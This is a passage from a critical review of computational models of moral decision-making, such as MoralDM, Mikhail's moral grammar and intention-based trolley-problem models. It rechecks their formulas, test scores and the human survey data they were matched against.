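The other module compares the new dilemma with ones that MoralDM has already solved. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that people draw analogies mainly by matching the relations between things, and give less weight to the things' own features. The engine finds which items and relations in a solved case correspond to those in the new one. It gives more weight to connected systems of relations, such as a choice that causes a rescue, than to scattered similarities. When a statement in the solved case is missing from the new one but connects to parts that match, the engine copies it to the new case as a "candidate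 inference".

The convoy dilemma concerns a famine and the plant dilemma a factory closure, but they have a similar logical form. Both offer a choice between acting and not acting, and acting rescues a larger group but harms a smaller one. The solved plant dilemma also records that the decision was inaction. Because inaction in one story corresponds to inaction in the other, the engine infers that the decision about the convoy should be inaction too.

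The module accepts such an inference only if the two cases are similar enough, according to a score that rewards deep shared structure and accounts for the cases' size. The two cases must also have the same order-of-magnitude relation between their utilities, so any mistake in that comparison affects both modules. The thesis adds a condition about whether the intentions behind the two decisions have moral value. If several solved cases qualify, the module picks the option that most of them support and breaks ties by their average similarity.

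Dehghani tried similarity thresholds between 0.35 and 0.6 on four dilemmas from the test set and chose 0.45, which worked best. The match between the convoy and the plant scored 0.474, so the module would have rejected it at 0.5, the next value up. Tuning the threshold on some of the test cases is a mild form of tailoring, and it happens after the language system has processed the text.

The analogy module also needs solved dilemmas to compare with new ones. Its memory starts empty, so the first-principles module has to solve the first dilemma using moral rules, and the researchers then add correct decisions to memory as they go. The stored solution to the plant dilemma includes the pure-deontological rule as the reason for the decision. When the analogy module uses that solution to recommend inaction for the convoy, it extends the rule to a new story, so its agreement with the first-principles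 module is weak evidence that either is right.

Blass and Forbus, who later extended MoralDM, point out that the original program compares a new dilemma with every case in memory, which would be impossible with as many memories as a person has. Their version first makes a quick, rough search for similar cases, then passes at most three of them to the Structure-Mapping Engine.

When both modules give the same answer, MoralDM uses it. If only one module reaches an answer, MoralDM uses that one, and if neither does, it makes no decision. In the 2008 papers, MoralDM follows the first-principles module whenever the two modules give different answers. In the thesis, it follows the analogy module if the solved case is very similar to the new one, which fits Dehghani's view that people often make moral decisions by recognising a familiar kind of situation. Both versions leave the convoy on its route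 because both modules select inaction.

### Checking the convoy calculation

The following check is independent of the MoralDM papers. It simply puts their numbers for the convoy into their formulas.

The starting value of k is correct. The absolute value of the ratio of 900 to −900 is 1, so k is 1 − 1 = 0. But ε is then 0/(1 − 0) = 0, not 1 as the papers state. The formula gives 1 only when k is one half. Adding or subtracting an ε of 0 leaves k at 0, whether or not a sacred value is involved.

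Suppose that ε is 1 anyway, and the sacred value raises k to 1. The difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800, while k times the larger magnitude is only 900, so the utilities are still distant. k would have to reach 2 to make them close. With k at 1, the utilitarian-deontological method would apply, and MoralDM would divert the trucks.

Perhaps the program ignores the minus sign and compares 900 with 900. The difference is then 0, which counts as close at every value of k. This leads to inaction, but the sacred value has no effect on the comparison. Neither way of treating the sign gives both results that the papers report.

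| Comparison | k = 0 (no sacred value) | k = 1 (sacred value) |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with −900 | Distant | Distant |
| 900 with 900 | Close | Close |
| Reported in the papers | Distant | Close |

The problem with the convoy arises in every dilemma, because this method counts each life twice, with opposite signs, which makes the two utilities equal and opposite. In *MoralDM*, for instance, Dehghani and colleagues give the traffic-safety dilemma utilities of 150 and −150. The formula therefore starts k at 0 whatever the numbers in the story, whether one person is killed to save a million or 100 are killed to save 1,000.

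### A different calculation in the code

These faults are in the published text and may not be in the program. Dehghani's thesis repeats the values k = 0 and ε = 1 in its main chapter, but the code in its appendix appears to compare the harm and benefit of a single option, rather than the utilities of the two options. For diverting the convoy, the harm is −100 and the benefit is 1,000.

With those numbers, k starts at 1 − 100/1,000, or 0.9, and ε is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the program ignores the minus sign, the difference is 900. A sacred value raises k to about 1.01, which allows a difference of up to 1,011, so the two numbers are close. Without a sacred value, k falls to about 0.79, which allows a difference of only 789, so the numbers are distant. The papers report the same results, although k slightly exceeds its supposed maximum of 1 in the first case.

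This is probably closer to what the program did, but the appendix does not include the rule for the final comparison. If that rule kept the minus sign, the difference would be 1,100, and the numbers would be distant even with a sacred value.

In the repaired calculation, k starts at the point where the two numbers only just count as close, so adding ε always leaves them close, whether the choice is one death against a million or 100 against 1,000. Oddly, the numbers alone would then never override a sacred value, and the utilitarian-deontological method could apply only if the story's causal structure lowered k.

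Dehghani and colleagues set out to model people as less sensitive to quantity when a sacred value is at stake, but this calculation makes the program completely insensitive to it. Bartels and Medin's students did take quantity into account. In both question formats, even those with a protected value for human life accepted substantial harm, on average, to prevent more.

### Agent and patient interventions

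MoralDM also adjusts k according to whether the rescuer acts on the agent or the patient of the harm. Waldmann and Dieterich's subjects favoured the better total outcome more in agent interventions than in patient interventions, so a program that follows them should be more sensitive to quantity in agent interventions. All three 2008 papers give the opposite rule, and two of them also report the finding backwards.

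| Work | In which case people are said to be more sensitive to quantity | Effect of agent intervention on MoralDM | Effect of indirect causation on MoralDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* | Agent intervention | Less sensitive | More sensitive |
| *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* | Patient intervention | Less sensitive | Less sensitive |
| *MoralDM* | Patient intervention | Less sensitive | Less sensitive |
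| Dehghani's thesis | Patient intervention | More sensitive | Less sensitive |

Taken literally, the rule in the 2008 papers would push MoralDM towards two choices in the bomb dilemma: leaving the bomb in place when it could be moved to the patio, and throwing a guest onto the bomb in the other version. People judged the opposite way in both cases. Since the researchers report that the program matched subjects on all four of Waldmann and Dieterich's stories, it probably did not follow the rule as printed.

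Dehghani's thesis supports this explanation. It still summarises the finding backwards, but its rule is correct, lowering k for agent interventions and raising it for patient interventions. The code in the appendix also makes the program less sensitive to quantity in patient interventions, and a note beside it cites Waldmann and Dieterich as the reason. The mistake in the papers may be only a slip in wording, which is easy to make because a higher k means lower sensitivity.

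The papers are also inconsistent about how sensitivity to quantity depends on whether an action causes harm directly or indirectly. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning*, *MoralDM* and the thesis all report that people are less sensitive to quantity when they cause harm directly, yet in all three the program is less sensitive when the harm is indirect. Only *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* has a rule that matches the reported finding. This inconsistency does not affect the convoy scenario, because the researchers see no difference in causal structure between its two options and use only the sacred value to set k.

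Even with the corrected rule, MoralDM's choice in the patio version of the bomb dilemma is unclear. With nine lives at stake against one, the calculation in the appendix would start k at 1 − 1/9, or 8/9. The sacred value adds ε and the agent intervention subtracts it, so k ends at 8/9. The difference of 8 then equals the limit of 8/9 × 9. The printed formula counts a tie as close, so the program would leave the bomb where it is, although subjects tended to recommend throwing it. To match their choice, the code must treat a tie as distant or handle the case in some way that the thesis does not describe.

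Blass and Forbus's version of MoralDM relies less on order-of-magnitude comparisons, though they do not revisit the convoy calculation. It no longer requires two dilemmas to share an order-of-magnitude relation before it accepts an analogy between them. It rejects an analogy only if the resulting inference contradicts something already known about the new dilemma, a test that would work equally well outside ethics.

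They also describe the bomb stories differently. Following the doctrine of double effect, their program records whether the harm is a means of preventing the greater harm or only a side effect. They acknowledge recent criticism of the doctrine but consider it the simplest account of the results they model. The doctrine fits the eight stories they use. However, a program that forbids using people as a means would give the wrong answer for Waldmann and Dieterich's looping-track story, in which subjects still favoured redirecting the train.

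## What MoralDM's scores show

Dehghani and colleagues report that MoralDM agreed with human subjects on 15 of 16 dilemmas. But on the 12 dilemmas from Ritov and Baron, a program that always recommended doing nothing would have scored higher than MoralDM.

The researchers ran three tests. In each, an answer was correct if it was the one most subjects gave.

| Dilemmas | MoralDM | First principles alone | Analogy alone |
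|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Ritov and Baron, four from Waldmann and Dieterich | 8 of 8 | 8 | 5 |
| All twelve from Ritov and Baron | 11 of 12 | 8 | 11 |
| All four from Waldmann and Dieterich | 4 of 4 | 4 | 3 |

The first test draws on the same stories as the other two, so the total is 16 dilemmas rather than 24. The analogy module missed three of the eight dilemmas in that test. It missed the first because its memory was empty, and two others because their causal structure was too different from anything it had stored.

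The first-principles module gave no answer to four of the dilemmas in Ritov and Baron's full set. One concerned Israeli settlements, and MoralDM had no rule stating that Israelis may hold their land sacred. The analogy module solved three of the four by comparing them with other stories, such as one about a nature preserve, but neither module could solve the remaining one.

### A coin and a program that never acts

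Dehghani and colleagues give a p value below 0.005 for the score of 8 out of 8. They do not name the test, but the figure fits a comparison with coin flips, which would get all eight right with probability (1/2)⁸, or 0.0039. In his thesis, Dehghani gives a p value below 0.01 for the score of 11 out of 12. Coin flips would do at least that well about 0.3% of the time.

Outperforming random choice is a weak test of MoralDM. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach*, Dehghani and colleagues state that subjects chose the option with the smaller total utility in all eight dilemmas. If so, the rule "choose the lower total" also scores 8 out of 8. That rule is absurd as a theory of moral judgement, because it would rule out throwing a rope to a drowning child.

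Always choosing "do nothing" is a more sensible rule and does just as well. In their later paper, Blass and Forbus concede that "do nothing" is the right answer to all their dilemmas except Waldmann and Dieterich's stories, so a system "could perform well by chance".

| Rule | First test, if subjects always chose the lower total | Ritov and Baron's twelve |
|---|---|---|
| MoralDM | 8 | 11 |
| Choose the lower total | 8 | 12 |
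| Do nothing | 8 | 12 |
| Choose the higher total | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin (average) | 4 | 6 |

The p values are also calculated as if errors on different dilemmas were independent, which is misleading when every dilemma has the same right answer. For example, if a programmer tossed one coin to decide whether a program would always act or never act, the program would have a 50% chance of a perfect score, however many dilemmas the test contained.

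It is harder to say how these rules would do on Waldmann and Dieterich's four stories, because the researchers describe that part of the test in different ways. In *MoralDM*, Dehghani and colleagues present it as a choice between the two variants of each story, such as throwing the bomb onto the patio or throwing a guest onto the bomb. They note that the variants have "identical outcome utilities", so the rule "choose the lower total" gives a tie. No subject made this choice, since each rated only one variant. Dehghani and colleagues converted the difference between two groups' ratings into one preference.

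In *Order of Magnitude Reasoning*, Dehghani and colleagues write only that subjects "often" chose the lower total. In the thesis, Dehghani describes the torpedo dilemma as a decision about destroying the torpedo. Waldmann and Dieterich's subjects favoured that option, which has the higher total, so MoralDM cannot have both agreed with the subjects and chosen the lower total in all eight dilemmas. The lower-total rule's perfect score is therefore only as reliable as the description in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach*, but the result for Ritov and Baron's dilemmas does not depend on that description.

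### The missing control dilemmas

A good test of MoralDM would include dilemmas in which people act, either because no sacred value is involved or because the benefit is so large that most people accept the harm. Ritov and Baron's set has neither kind, at least according to the researchers' account of what the subjects chose.

This leaves most of the first-principles module untested. Where utility theory gives the wrong answer every time, every correct answer must come from the pure-deontological method, so a fault in either of the other two methods would not have lowered the score.

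Dehghani and colleagues argue that the order-of-magnitude comparison was "essential to providing the correct answer", since all the cases involved sacred values. To establish that, they would need to rerun the tests without the comparison, which they do not report doing. A much shorter program that refuses to act whenever it finds a sacred value would give the same answers to Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, as long as it recognised the value.

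Dehghani and colleagues also take the results as support for their account of quantity sensitivity. But each dilemma had only one set of numbers, so the tests do not show whether MoralDM would send the convoy to the second camp if it could save a million people there, or whether its answer would change at the same point as people's answers. Ritov and Baron's harm thresholds and Bartels and Medin's experiment, which the MoralDM team cites, had already provided suitable data for testing this.

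### How much help the program had

The researchers' main defence against the charge that they could tailor MoralDM's inputs is that controlled English, a shared language system and a general knowledge base of 1.2 million facts limited their freedom to do so. These constraints are real, but they applied to only eight of the sixteen dilemmas, because the researchers encoded the other eight by hand.

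Dehghani and colleagues could have raised the first-principles module's score by writing a special rule for each dilemma it missed, but they rejected this as psychologically implausible.

Their second defence is that each module can answer dilemmas the other cannot. In the first test, the rules supplied three answers that analogy could not, and with Ritov and Baron's full set, analogy supplied three that the rules could not. Yet in each test one module alone matched the whole program's score. Combining them improves the score only across all sixteen dilemmas, where the rules alone solve 12, analogy alone solves 14 and both together solve 15.

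The analogy module's score of 14 should also be discounted somewhat, because for each dilemma the researchers gave the module the solved versions of all the others in the set. It therefore had 11 answers to draw on for each of Ritov and Baron's twelve dilemmas. Both modules failed on the same one of those twelve, so its stored answer must have come from the researchers. If every stored answer is "do nothing", a sound analogy will also recommend doing nothing.

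### More cases, more answers

To test whether the analogy module learns from experience, Dehghani and colleagues took the eight solved dilemmas from the first test and built all 254 possible case libraries containing between one and seven of them. They then ran the module on each dilemma missing from each library. This gave, for example, 56 trials with one case in memory and 8 with seven.

The share of correct answers rose steadily with the size of the library (r = .97), and the share of dilemmas with no answer fell (r = −.95). The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the increase is not statistically reliable. The largest library had only eight trials, so 25% is two wrong answers.

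Dehghani interprets this as a shift from calculating to recognising familiar situations, much as a person might make with experience. The numbers support only the more limited conclusion that the module answers more often because a larger memory is more likely to contain a case similar enough for it to use. If the module were learning which similarities matter, one would hope to see its mistakes become rarer, but they did not.

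### When the subjects chose to act

Dehghani supplied the missing control dilemmas by accident when he gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 university and final-year school students in Iran. He expected those with sacred values to refuse, as the earlier subjects reportedly had.

| Dilemma | Participants with the sacred value | Share of these who chose to act |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy | 67% | 79% |
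| Fish | 42% | 81% |
| Forest | 29% | 11% |
| Factory | 23% | 15% |

In the convoy dilemma, about 53% of all participants held life sacred and still diverted the trucks, so a majority diverted them whatever the rest chose. MoralDM, as it stood, would have left the trucks on their route.

Many participants said that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one is justified. Dehghani argues that this differs from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, because these people consider the value sacred and give up some of it to preserve more of it. He links this to the importance of sacrifice in Iranian culture. He added a rule that makes MoralDM choose the better total when an option involves a sacrifice the culture considers moral. With this rule, the program matched the Iranian answers to all four dilemmas.

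That score is weak evidence for the rule, since Dehghani wrote it after seeing the answers. The rule also relies on entries for which sacrifices a culture approves of, and one entry for people and another for fish are enough to separate the two dilemmas where participants acted from the two where they refused. A fairer test would use the unchanged rule to predict Iranian answers to new dilemmas.

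The cultural explanation is uncertain too. Dehghani did not give the same questionnaire to an American group, and most of Bartels and Medin's American students also accepted some harm in the convoy dilemma. The Iranian participants may have been unusual only compared with the subjects MoralDM was built to match.

### Stories that people already know

In *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) tested the idea behind the analogy module on people. They asked whether Iranians judge new dilemmas by comparing them with famous stories. In one story, the champion wrestler Pourya Vali deliberately loses a match after hearing his opponent's mother pray for the prize money so that her son can buy a house. In another, a boy named Hossein destroys a tank in the Iran–Iraq war by jumping under it with a grenade.

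The researchers wrote new dilemmas that resembled the original stories in different ways, and never showed participants the originals. One kind had a surface change, such as replacing wrestling with ping-pong, that kept the moral point. Another had a structural change that altered the point, for example by making the mother want the money for expensive clothes. A third kind made both changes, and a fourth altered the sacred value, for example by swapping the roles of the two wrestlers. The participants were 364 Iranians and a control group of 48 American undergraduates unfamiliar with the stories. Each person read one version of a dilemma. In his thesis, Dehghani added a third story, about a farmer who risks his life to stop a train.

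He then simulated the results by storing the three original stories in MoralDM's memory. When a dilemma differed from a stored story only on the surface, the program copied the hero's sacrifice. When the structure or the sacred value differed, it rejected the analogy and chose whatever benefited the main character. The table shows these choices alongside the percentage of people who chose the sacrifice.

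| Change to the story | MoralDM's choice | Wrestler: Iranians / Americans | Soldier: Iranians / Americans | Farmer: Iranians / Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sacrifice | 83 / 7 | 50 / 33 | 83 / 46 |
| Structure | Self-interest | 65 / 0 | 32 / 17 | 56 / 37 |
| Both | Self-interest | 82 / 0 | 45 / 25 | 47 / 48 |
| Sacred value | Self-interest | 68 / 0 | 30 / 22 | Not tested |

Dehghani concludes that MoralDM matched the Iranian participants because it distinguished between the variants, which is a different standard from the one he used for the earlier dilemmas. When its choices are compared with the majority choice on each variant, MoralDM matches the Iranians on 6 of the 11 and differs on 4, and the Iranians were evenly split on the other. A program that always chose the sacrifice would get the same result. With the stories removed from its memory, MoralDM matches the American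 majority on every variant, but only by choosing self-interest every time.

It makes more sense to model the pattern across variants than the majority choice, and the simulation partly reproduces that pattern. Iranians did choose the sacrifice less often after a structural change alone. But in the wrestler story they chose it about as often when both surface and structure had changed (82%) as when only the surface had (83%). Dehghani and colleagues suggest that the version with both changes reminded people of other stories that praise sacrifice, which MoralDM did not have in memory. Nearly a third of those who read that version did name a different story.

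The structural changes also made the sacrifice less worthwhile. In one story, the reason for deliberately losing a match became clothes instead of a house. In the soldier story, the boy no longer needed to die, because he could save the city by alerting his commander, who would order a strike. This is a problem for the whole experiment, because even someone who had never heard of Hossein might be less willing to choose the sacrifice after these changes. In the soldier story, the share choosing it fell by 16 percentage points among Americans and 18 among Iranians, which suggests that the changes had this effect. The American drop is not statistically reliable, but with only about a dozen people reading each variant, the sample was too small to rule out an effect of this size.

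The Iranian participants' own reports are better evidence for analogy. Among those who thought of the wrestler story, 76% chose to lose the match. Those who chose this sacrifice mentioned structural similarities to the story more often than surface ones. But participants made their choice before naming a story, so the choice could have shaped what they remembered.

### A test with both answers

Blass and Forbus designed their 2015 experiment so that the same answer would not be right in every dilemma. They used only Waldmann and Dieterich's stories and treated the two variants of each story as separate dilemmas. The right answer was to act in four of the eight dilemmas and not to act in the other four, so a model that always chose to do nothing would score only 4 out of 8. The two variants of a story are also easy to confuse. The two bomb dilemmas, for example, resemble each other far more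 than either resembles a train dilemma with the same right answer.

The experiment compared four ways for the program to use solved cases: an exhaustive search of the cases, a quick search of individual cases, a quick search of generalisations, and a search of cases and generalisations together. To form a generalisation, the program merges similar stories, replaces particulars such as the bomb or the train with an abstract item, and records how often each fact occurred. Facts that few of the stories share then drop out of the comparison.

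MoralDM solved every dilemma when it had the other seven in memory and used exhaustive search, generalisations alone or the mixed method. It solved 75% with the same seven in memory when it used individual cases alone. Generalisations worked as well as exhaustive search regardless of how many dilemmas were in memory, and they didn't require comparing the new dilemma with all of them.

Blass and Forbus note that their check for contradictions with known facts made wrong answers impossible. The program could only be right or give no answer, so its accuracy figures reflect how often it answered. Each solved case came with the right choice and, as they explain in their supplement, a justification. The justification recorded whether the harm was a means of preventing the greater harm, and that fact separates the four dilemmas where people favoured acting from the four where they did not. The program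 had already worked out whether the harm was such a means in each new dilemma before searching for an analogy.

Most of the apparent learning comes from the rising chance that a larger library contains a case of the matching type. According to the supplement, one such case was nearly always enough for a solution, and no method succeeded without one. Each dilemma has three matching cases among the other seven, so a library of one case contains a match 43% of the time, a library of two 71%, and a library of four 97%. Any method that could reliably find a match would improve at about this rate.

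Blass and Forbus also report that their program outperformed the original analogy module, which reached at most 75%, on the same eight dilemmas. However, Dehghani's thesis indicates that the original module was tested on a mixed set that included four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas. Also, only one of the two programs being compared could give wrong answers.

Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary, but suggest that generalisations model human moral reasoning more faithfully than individual cases do. The experiment shows that generalisations help a program find the right precedent. A higher score cannot settle whether people store moral stories as generalisations, because people also confuse similar stories and a faithful model ought to make some of their mistakes.

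### From matching people to learning norms

Later work from the same laboratory moved away from matching majorities. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) studies how a program could learn social norms from what people tell it, and draws on the distinction between what is normal and what is normative. A program that learns only from people's statements will also learn their bad norms. Olson argues that such a program needs moral axioms as a foundation, and proposes testing it with questions such as "what if the data said otherwise?"

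Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a model of this kind, with fixed moral prohibitions and rules for reasoning about what is permitted or required. They adapted a questionnaire from research on moral development to test whether the model could reach moral conclusions that contradicted the testimony it received. It still judged moral situations correctly, which a program that repeated the majority of its teachers would not do, and it could learn ordinary conventions. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* extends the approach with a method for deciding when to adopt norms from others and includes three empirical evaluations.

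## Models that judge by intention and causal structure

MoralDM works from a list of sacred values and a count of lives. Other models represent how an action brings about its results, because people can give opposite verdicts on two actions with the same death toll, as in two standard trolley cases. In the switch case, the basic trolley problem, a bystander can divert the trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge case there is no side track, but the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Both acts kill one person and save five, so a model that only counts lives must treat them alike, but people accept diverting the trolley much more readily than pushing the man.

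*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) points to two differences that could explain this. The large man's death is a means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect. The push also requires physical force against a person. The models below rely on the first difference.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, explains these verdicts by analogy with language. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and the linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that they follow an unconscious grammar. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) proposes that people have a similar, innate faculty for judging acts. On this view, people are intuitive lawyers who sort the events of a story into legal categories. The most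 important category for the trolley cases is battery, harmful contact with someone who has not consented to it.

The analysis breaks a story into acts and orders them by time. Mikhail (2017) draws the result as a tree in the lecture slides *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*. The tree runs from the bystander's bodily movement through the means to the end, which in both cases is preventing the train from killing the men on the track. Side effects branch off this path.

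| Part of the tree | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throwing the switch; turning the train | Touching the man (battery); throwing him (battery); causing the train to hit him (battery) |
| End | Preventing the train from killing the men | Preventing the train from killing the men |
| Side effects | Causing the train to hit the man (battery); his death (homicide) | His death (homicide) |

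The two trees differ in timing. At the switch, the men are safe as soon as the train turns, before it hits the man on the side track. On the footbridge, the train has to hit the man before the others are safe.

Two rules then produce the verdict. One prohibits intentional battery. The other, the doctrine of double effect, excuses battery that is a side effect of achieving a large enough good. In the switch case, the battery is a side effect of saving more lives, so the act is permissible. In the footbridge case, the bystander commits three batteries as a means of rescue, so the doctrine does not excuse them and the act is impermissible.

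The man's death is a side effect in both trees, since the rescue requires his body on the track but not his death. A rule that prohibited only killing as a means would therefore allow the push, which is why Mikhail's account depends on battery as well as homicide.

In an early survey by Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 40 answers differed sharply between the switch and push cases (χ² = 29.0, p < .001). For example, the result would be this large if 19 of 20 people permitted the switch and 2 of 20 permitted the push. In Mikhail's 2007 article, 90% of a diverse group permitted diverting the trolley, while 92% thought it wrong for a surgeon to kill one person and use the organs to save five.

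Some subjects could not explain their answers. One wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario." Mikhail takes such comments as a sign that the rules are unconscious, but the comments fit other explanations equally well. Joshua Greene and colleagues attribute people's intuitions to an emotional response, inherited from primate ancestors, that competes with abstract reasoning. Someone who recoils from pushing a man might be just as unable to explain the choice.

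### Double effect as an algorithm

The doctrine is much older than trolley problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* discusses Thomas Aquinas's account of self-defence, which permits force proportionate to the threat but no more than necessary.

Mikhail draws his trees by hand, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, consider his notation too informal to automate. Their own version uses a logical language that can express what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. An action passes if it meets these conditions:

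- It is not forbidden in itself.
- Its net benefit exceeds a set threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.
- The agent would prefer not to be in the situation at all.

The program leaves out the last condition, which requires reasoning about what the agent would have wanted if things had been different. To check whether a harm is a means, it deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then tests whether the good effect still follows. In the researchers' trolley stories, two people are on the main track and a third may be sacrificed. If the program deletes the third person from the switch story, the trolley still turns and the two people still survive, so the harm is a side effect. If it deletes that person from the pushing story, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so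 the harm is a means.

The switch therefore passes. The push meets every other condition the program checks and fails only because the harm is a means. But the program infers that the bystander intends to save the pair only because the researchers have specified that the bystander ought to do so.

An earlier program by Berreby and colleagues applies the doctrine using only the nature of the act and its effects. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes the program as rejecting an act that is intrinsically bad, that reaches a good effect through a bad one, or whose overall effects are bad. Ignoring intentions makes the program easier to implement, but it cannot distinguish two agents who do the same thing for different reasons. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving systems, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. If each must hit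 either a human or a dog, both hit the dog, but only the system without the bad intention complies with the doctrine. Comparing the systems' choices with people's would not reveal this difference, and nobody could verify it in a system whose intentions are hidden.

### A graded score from inferred intentions

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that estimates the probability that an agent intended harm and converts it into a degree of permissibility, whereas the rules described so far give a yes or no.

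The model represents a dilemma as an influence diagram, a network of decisions, events and utilities joined by arrows that show what depends on what. In the switch case, the decision determines which track the trolley takes, and the track determines whom it hits and kills. For an agent who values all lives equally, saving the five has a utility of 5 and killing the one has a utility of −1, so the best plan is to throw the switch.

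The model infers which results the agent intended by removing parts of the diagram and recalculating the best plan. If the plan changes, the model counts the removed results as intended. Saving the five people is intended because the agent would have no reason to throw the switch if they weren't there. The agent would still throw it if the man on the side track were absent, so hitting and killing him are unintended. The model selects the smallest sets of results that pass this test, to exclude irrelevant ones.

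This works if the observer already knows what the agent wants. Usually the observer has to guess, so the model assigns a prior probability to the agent wanting people dead and updates it after seeing the action. Suppose an agent turns the trolley away from one stranger and towards five. Someone who valued lives equally would not have turned it, so malice becomes a likely explanation. If that one person is instead the agent's brother, favouritism is a more innocent explanation.

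Let h be the probability that the agent intended harm, and Δ the number of lives saved minus the number lost. With the researchers' parameter values, the model calculates

I = 1 / (1 + exp(−7(0.3 − h))),

U = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3Δ)),

permissibility = 0.8 × I + 0.2 × U.

In this model, suspicion of malice affects the permissibility score much more than the number of lives does. For example, if the switch saves five and kills one, Δ is 4, and with h at 0.1 the score is about 0.80. Raising h to 0.5 lowers the score to 0.31, while keeping h at 0.1 and saving only one person instead of five lowers it to 0.74.

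Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 people recruited online. Each story put one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on each track. The researchers used all 11 arrangements with a single person on at least one track. In the reported trials, a man named Hank has thrown the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated whether he believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

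Participants found throwing the switch more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They were less willing to permit killing the brother than killing a stranger, which a count of lives cannot explain. The model's predictions correlated with their average answers at R = 0.97. It had five adjustable parameters, one of which makes a brother worth 30 strangers to an agent who favours loved ones. A version with three parameters reached 0.95.

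However, all 11 arrangements use an ordinary side track, so the people who die are never a means of saving the others. The high correlation supports the model's account of how people infer malice and favouritism, but these arrangements do not test the distinction between means and side effects, which was the reason for bringing intention into the trolley problem.

The paper also introduces a track with two switches, where the first sends the trolley towards five people and the second diverts it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible unless the agent plans to throw the second. The model can rate the first step as acceptable because it evaluates the whole plan. The researchers left testing this case with human subjects for later work.

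### The man on the loop

The looping track from Waldmann and Dieterich's second experiment does test the distinction. In the usual version, one man on the loop stops the trolley before it reaches the five. His body is as necessary to the rescue as the large man's, although nobody pushes him. Hitting him is a battery that comes before the rescue, so Mikhail's two rules prohibit throwing the switch. The deletion test gives the same result, because the trolley would kill the five if the man weren't there.

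Most people still approve of redirecting the train around a loop. Waldmann and Dieterich's subjects favoured it almost as strongly as redirecting the train onto an ordinary side track. Awad and colleagues asked 70,000 visitors to a website what the bystander should do in all three trolley cases, and averaged the results across 42 countries.

| Case | Chose the sacrifice | Verdict of double effect | Value of h that would give this score |
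|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | Permissible | 0.08 |
| Loop | 72% | Impermissible | 0.17 |
| Footbridge | 51% | Impermissible | 0.33 |

If a model must match the majority's judgement, the doctrine fails on the loop case and does not clearly succeed even on the footbridge. The approval rate for the push is far higher than in Mikhail's early survey. The visitors were volunteers, about a third of them college-educated young men, and they were asked what the man should do, not what was permissible. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen in recent decades.

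Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not compute a score for the loop, so the last column of the table is calculated from the published formula. They observe that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. The plan changes if the model removes the hit, because the trolley then comes back and kills the five, but it stays the same if the model removes only the death. They suggest that the intended hit explains why people find the loop less permissible than the side track.

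That is the right direction, but the size of the predicted effect depends on whether a hit counts as harm. If it does, h is 1 and the score falls to 0.16. If only the death counts, h is the same as for the ordinary side track and the score does not fall. The visitors' answers lie between these predictions, much closer to the second. A modeller could get either result by choosing what to label as harm, which is the tailorability problem again.

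Defenders of double effect can point out that it predicts the order of the cases. In every country that Awad and colleagues studied, people chose the sacrifice most often at the switch, then on the loop, then on the footbridge. The difference between the switch and the loop is small, and an earlier project with much smaller samples found it reliably in only 11 of 19 countries. Waldmann and Dieterich had about 40 people in each group, so their experiment could easily have missed this difference. Both sets of results make sense if using someone as a means matters a little, but a rule that prohibits it outright implies that it should matter a lot.

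Another reply extends the linguistic analogy by using Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's competence, meaning the grammar itself, and performance, which includes slips and misreadings. Perhaps people apply the doctrine correctly but to an incorrect tree, because they do not notice that the man on the loop is a means. Awad and colleagues say that many people find it hard to decide whether his death is intended. However, Waldmann and Dieterich told their subjects explicitly that the train would reach the larger group if the bus on the loop were not there, and the subjects still recommended redirecting the train.

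The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed revising the doctrine of double effect. Her doctrine of triple effect permits an act that uses harm as a means, provided that the agent does not intend the harm. This could allow the loop, but in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program the push fails only because the harm is a means, so dropping that condition would allow the push too. To allow only the loop, the program would need an account of intention on which the bystander intends to harm the man on the bridge but not the man on the loop.

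A graded model could distinguish the loop from the footbridge by counting the batteries used as means. Mikhail's footbridge tree contains three, and a tree for the loop would contain one. The count would put the cases in the right order, although the modeller would still have to decide how much weight to give each battery. Yu and colleagues take a related approach in which intention and causation both contribute to an action's utility, so no single feature has to determine the verdict. The Kleiman-Weiner model could similarly treat an intended hit as less serious than an intended death. That would help with the loop but would not explain the gap between the loop and the footbridge, because the agent intends the same kind of collision in both. Physical force, or Waldmann and Dieterich's distinction between moving the trolley and moving the victim, might explain that gap.

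### Where the inferred intention comes from

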